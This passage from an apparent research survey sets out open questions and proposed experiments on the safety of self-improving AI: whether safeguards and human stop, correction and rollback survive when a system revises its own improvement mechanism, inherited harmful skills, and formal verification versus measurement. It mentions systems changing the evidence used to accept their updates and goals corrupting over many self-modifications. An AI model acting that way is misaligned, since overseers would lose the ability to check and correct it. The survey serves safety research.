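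| Changing evaluators | How should outside checks respond when a system changes the evidence used to accept updates? | Have the old and new evaluators judge the same frozen candidates, and compare both with a protected reference |
| Long-term risk | How long do inherited failures last, and when do they return? | Start from clean and contaminated versions and vary how often later versions reuse the affected parts |
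| Improving safeguards | Do safeguards that adapt to new failures still prevent old ones? | Compare fixed safeguards with ones that an unchanged or a revised mechanism updates |
| Human control | What can people still stop or undo after the system changes how it works? | Give stop, correction and rollback commands at similar moments before and after a change |
| Trade-offs | How many good updates do stricter tests reject, and how much privacy do detailed logs cost? | Apply different thresholds to the same candidates and different logging rules to the same runs |
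| Different users | Whose results should decide whether the system accepts an update? | Compare selection by average performance with selection that also protects each group |

Pu and colleagues recommend testing changes to an improvement mechanism with paired continuations. Researchers make two copies of the same version, replace the old mechanism with the revised one in only one copy, and give both equal budgets. They then compare the later versions that each copy produces. This separates the effect of the new mechanism from problems that both copies inherited.

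Recovery methods need similar tests. In one study that the survey cites, harmful skills stayed in a system after researchers removed the material that had created them. Future experiments could compare removing the source, restoring an old version, and cleaning every affected memory, file and successor. A safeguard would succeed if violations stayed rare through many later updates and people could still stop the system. If violations returned even though the improvement mechanism had not changed, the successors would probably have inherited the cause.

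Studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement mechanism have focused more on capability gains than on whether safeguards and human control survive. For robots, researchers first have to show that the recursion works. Luo and colleagues found no study on physical robots that isolated the gains due to recursion, and propose a two-round experiment to do so. It would test whether knowledge from earlier repairs makes an improver better at its next revision, and whether the better improver then helps to improve itself.

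### Learned parts that are small or separable

Proofs about large networks may remain impractical, so another task is to design systems that don't need them. Chlipala wants to combine deep learning and logic in intelligent systems that are designed from the start to be easier to specify and verify. Tegmark and Omohundro put more hope in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and in AI systems that write proofs.

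Axon's verified checker is an example of separating a guarantee from the learned part of a system, because nobody has to trust the language model that wrote the optimisations. An architecture for more general AI would succeed if its learned part performed most of the task, its guarantee still held after retraining, and it performed nearly as well as an unrestricted model. Few developers would choose separable systems if they remained far less capable. Extending the approach beyond optimisation is difficult because nobody knows what certificate should accompany good advice, whereas optimised code can come with a certificate that it is equivalent to the original.

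Speed could also become a problem. A commenter on *Rewrite all the code all the time* points out that engineers put enormous effort into making AI models run faster but very little into verification tools. The commenter therefore favours new hardware and software designed for proof.

### What to work on first

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for building provable systems now. They expect the necessary tools to be feasible soon and see no other path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that people don't need to understand a long proof, since about 300 lines of Python can check one. *Proofs, Not Prayers* responds to rapid AI progress with a research agenda based mainly on formal methods, called "scalable formal oversight". The AI-written compilers support this position for ordinary software, but much less so where the specification concerns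 people or the physical world.

Others have argued for working out the theory of self-trust first, because small risks add up over many changes. If each self-modification has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a system's goals, the system has about a 95% chance of keeping them intact through 50 changes but almost no chance of doing so through a million. Careful judgement might therefore be enough for a few large improvements, while a long series would need something close to proof.

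*Trustworthy automated philosophy?* considers having AI develop the theory. People would build an agent with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself perhaps tens of times. The improved agent would then design a decision-making framework reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. People would need less theory in advance, but they would have to trust the agent's philosophical judgement, which no proof checker can verify. A fixed outside gate makes the theory less urgent for software with a clear specification, but the theory is still needed for systems that must approve changes to their own goals or standards.

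A third group expects proof to arrive too late or cover too little. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who built only such tools would lose out to those building generally capable AI. For large learned models, measurement is currently the only practical option.

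Slower AI development would give all of this research more time. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* quotes a proposal for an international agreement that would limit the computing power used for training, track AI chips and prohibit research towards superintelligence. Its proponents believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. They also warn that new AI methods could make it less effective if countries delay.
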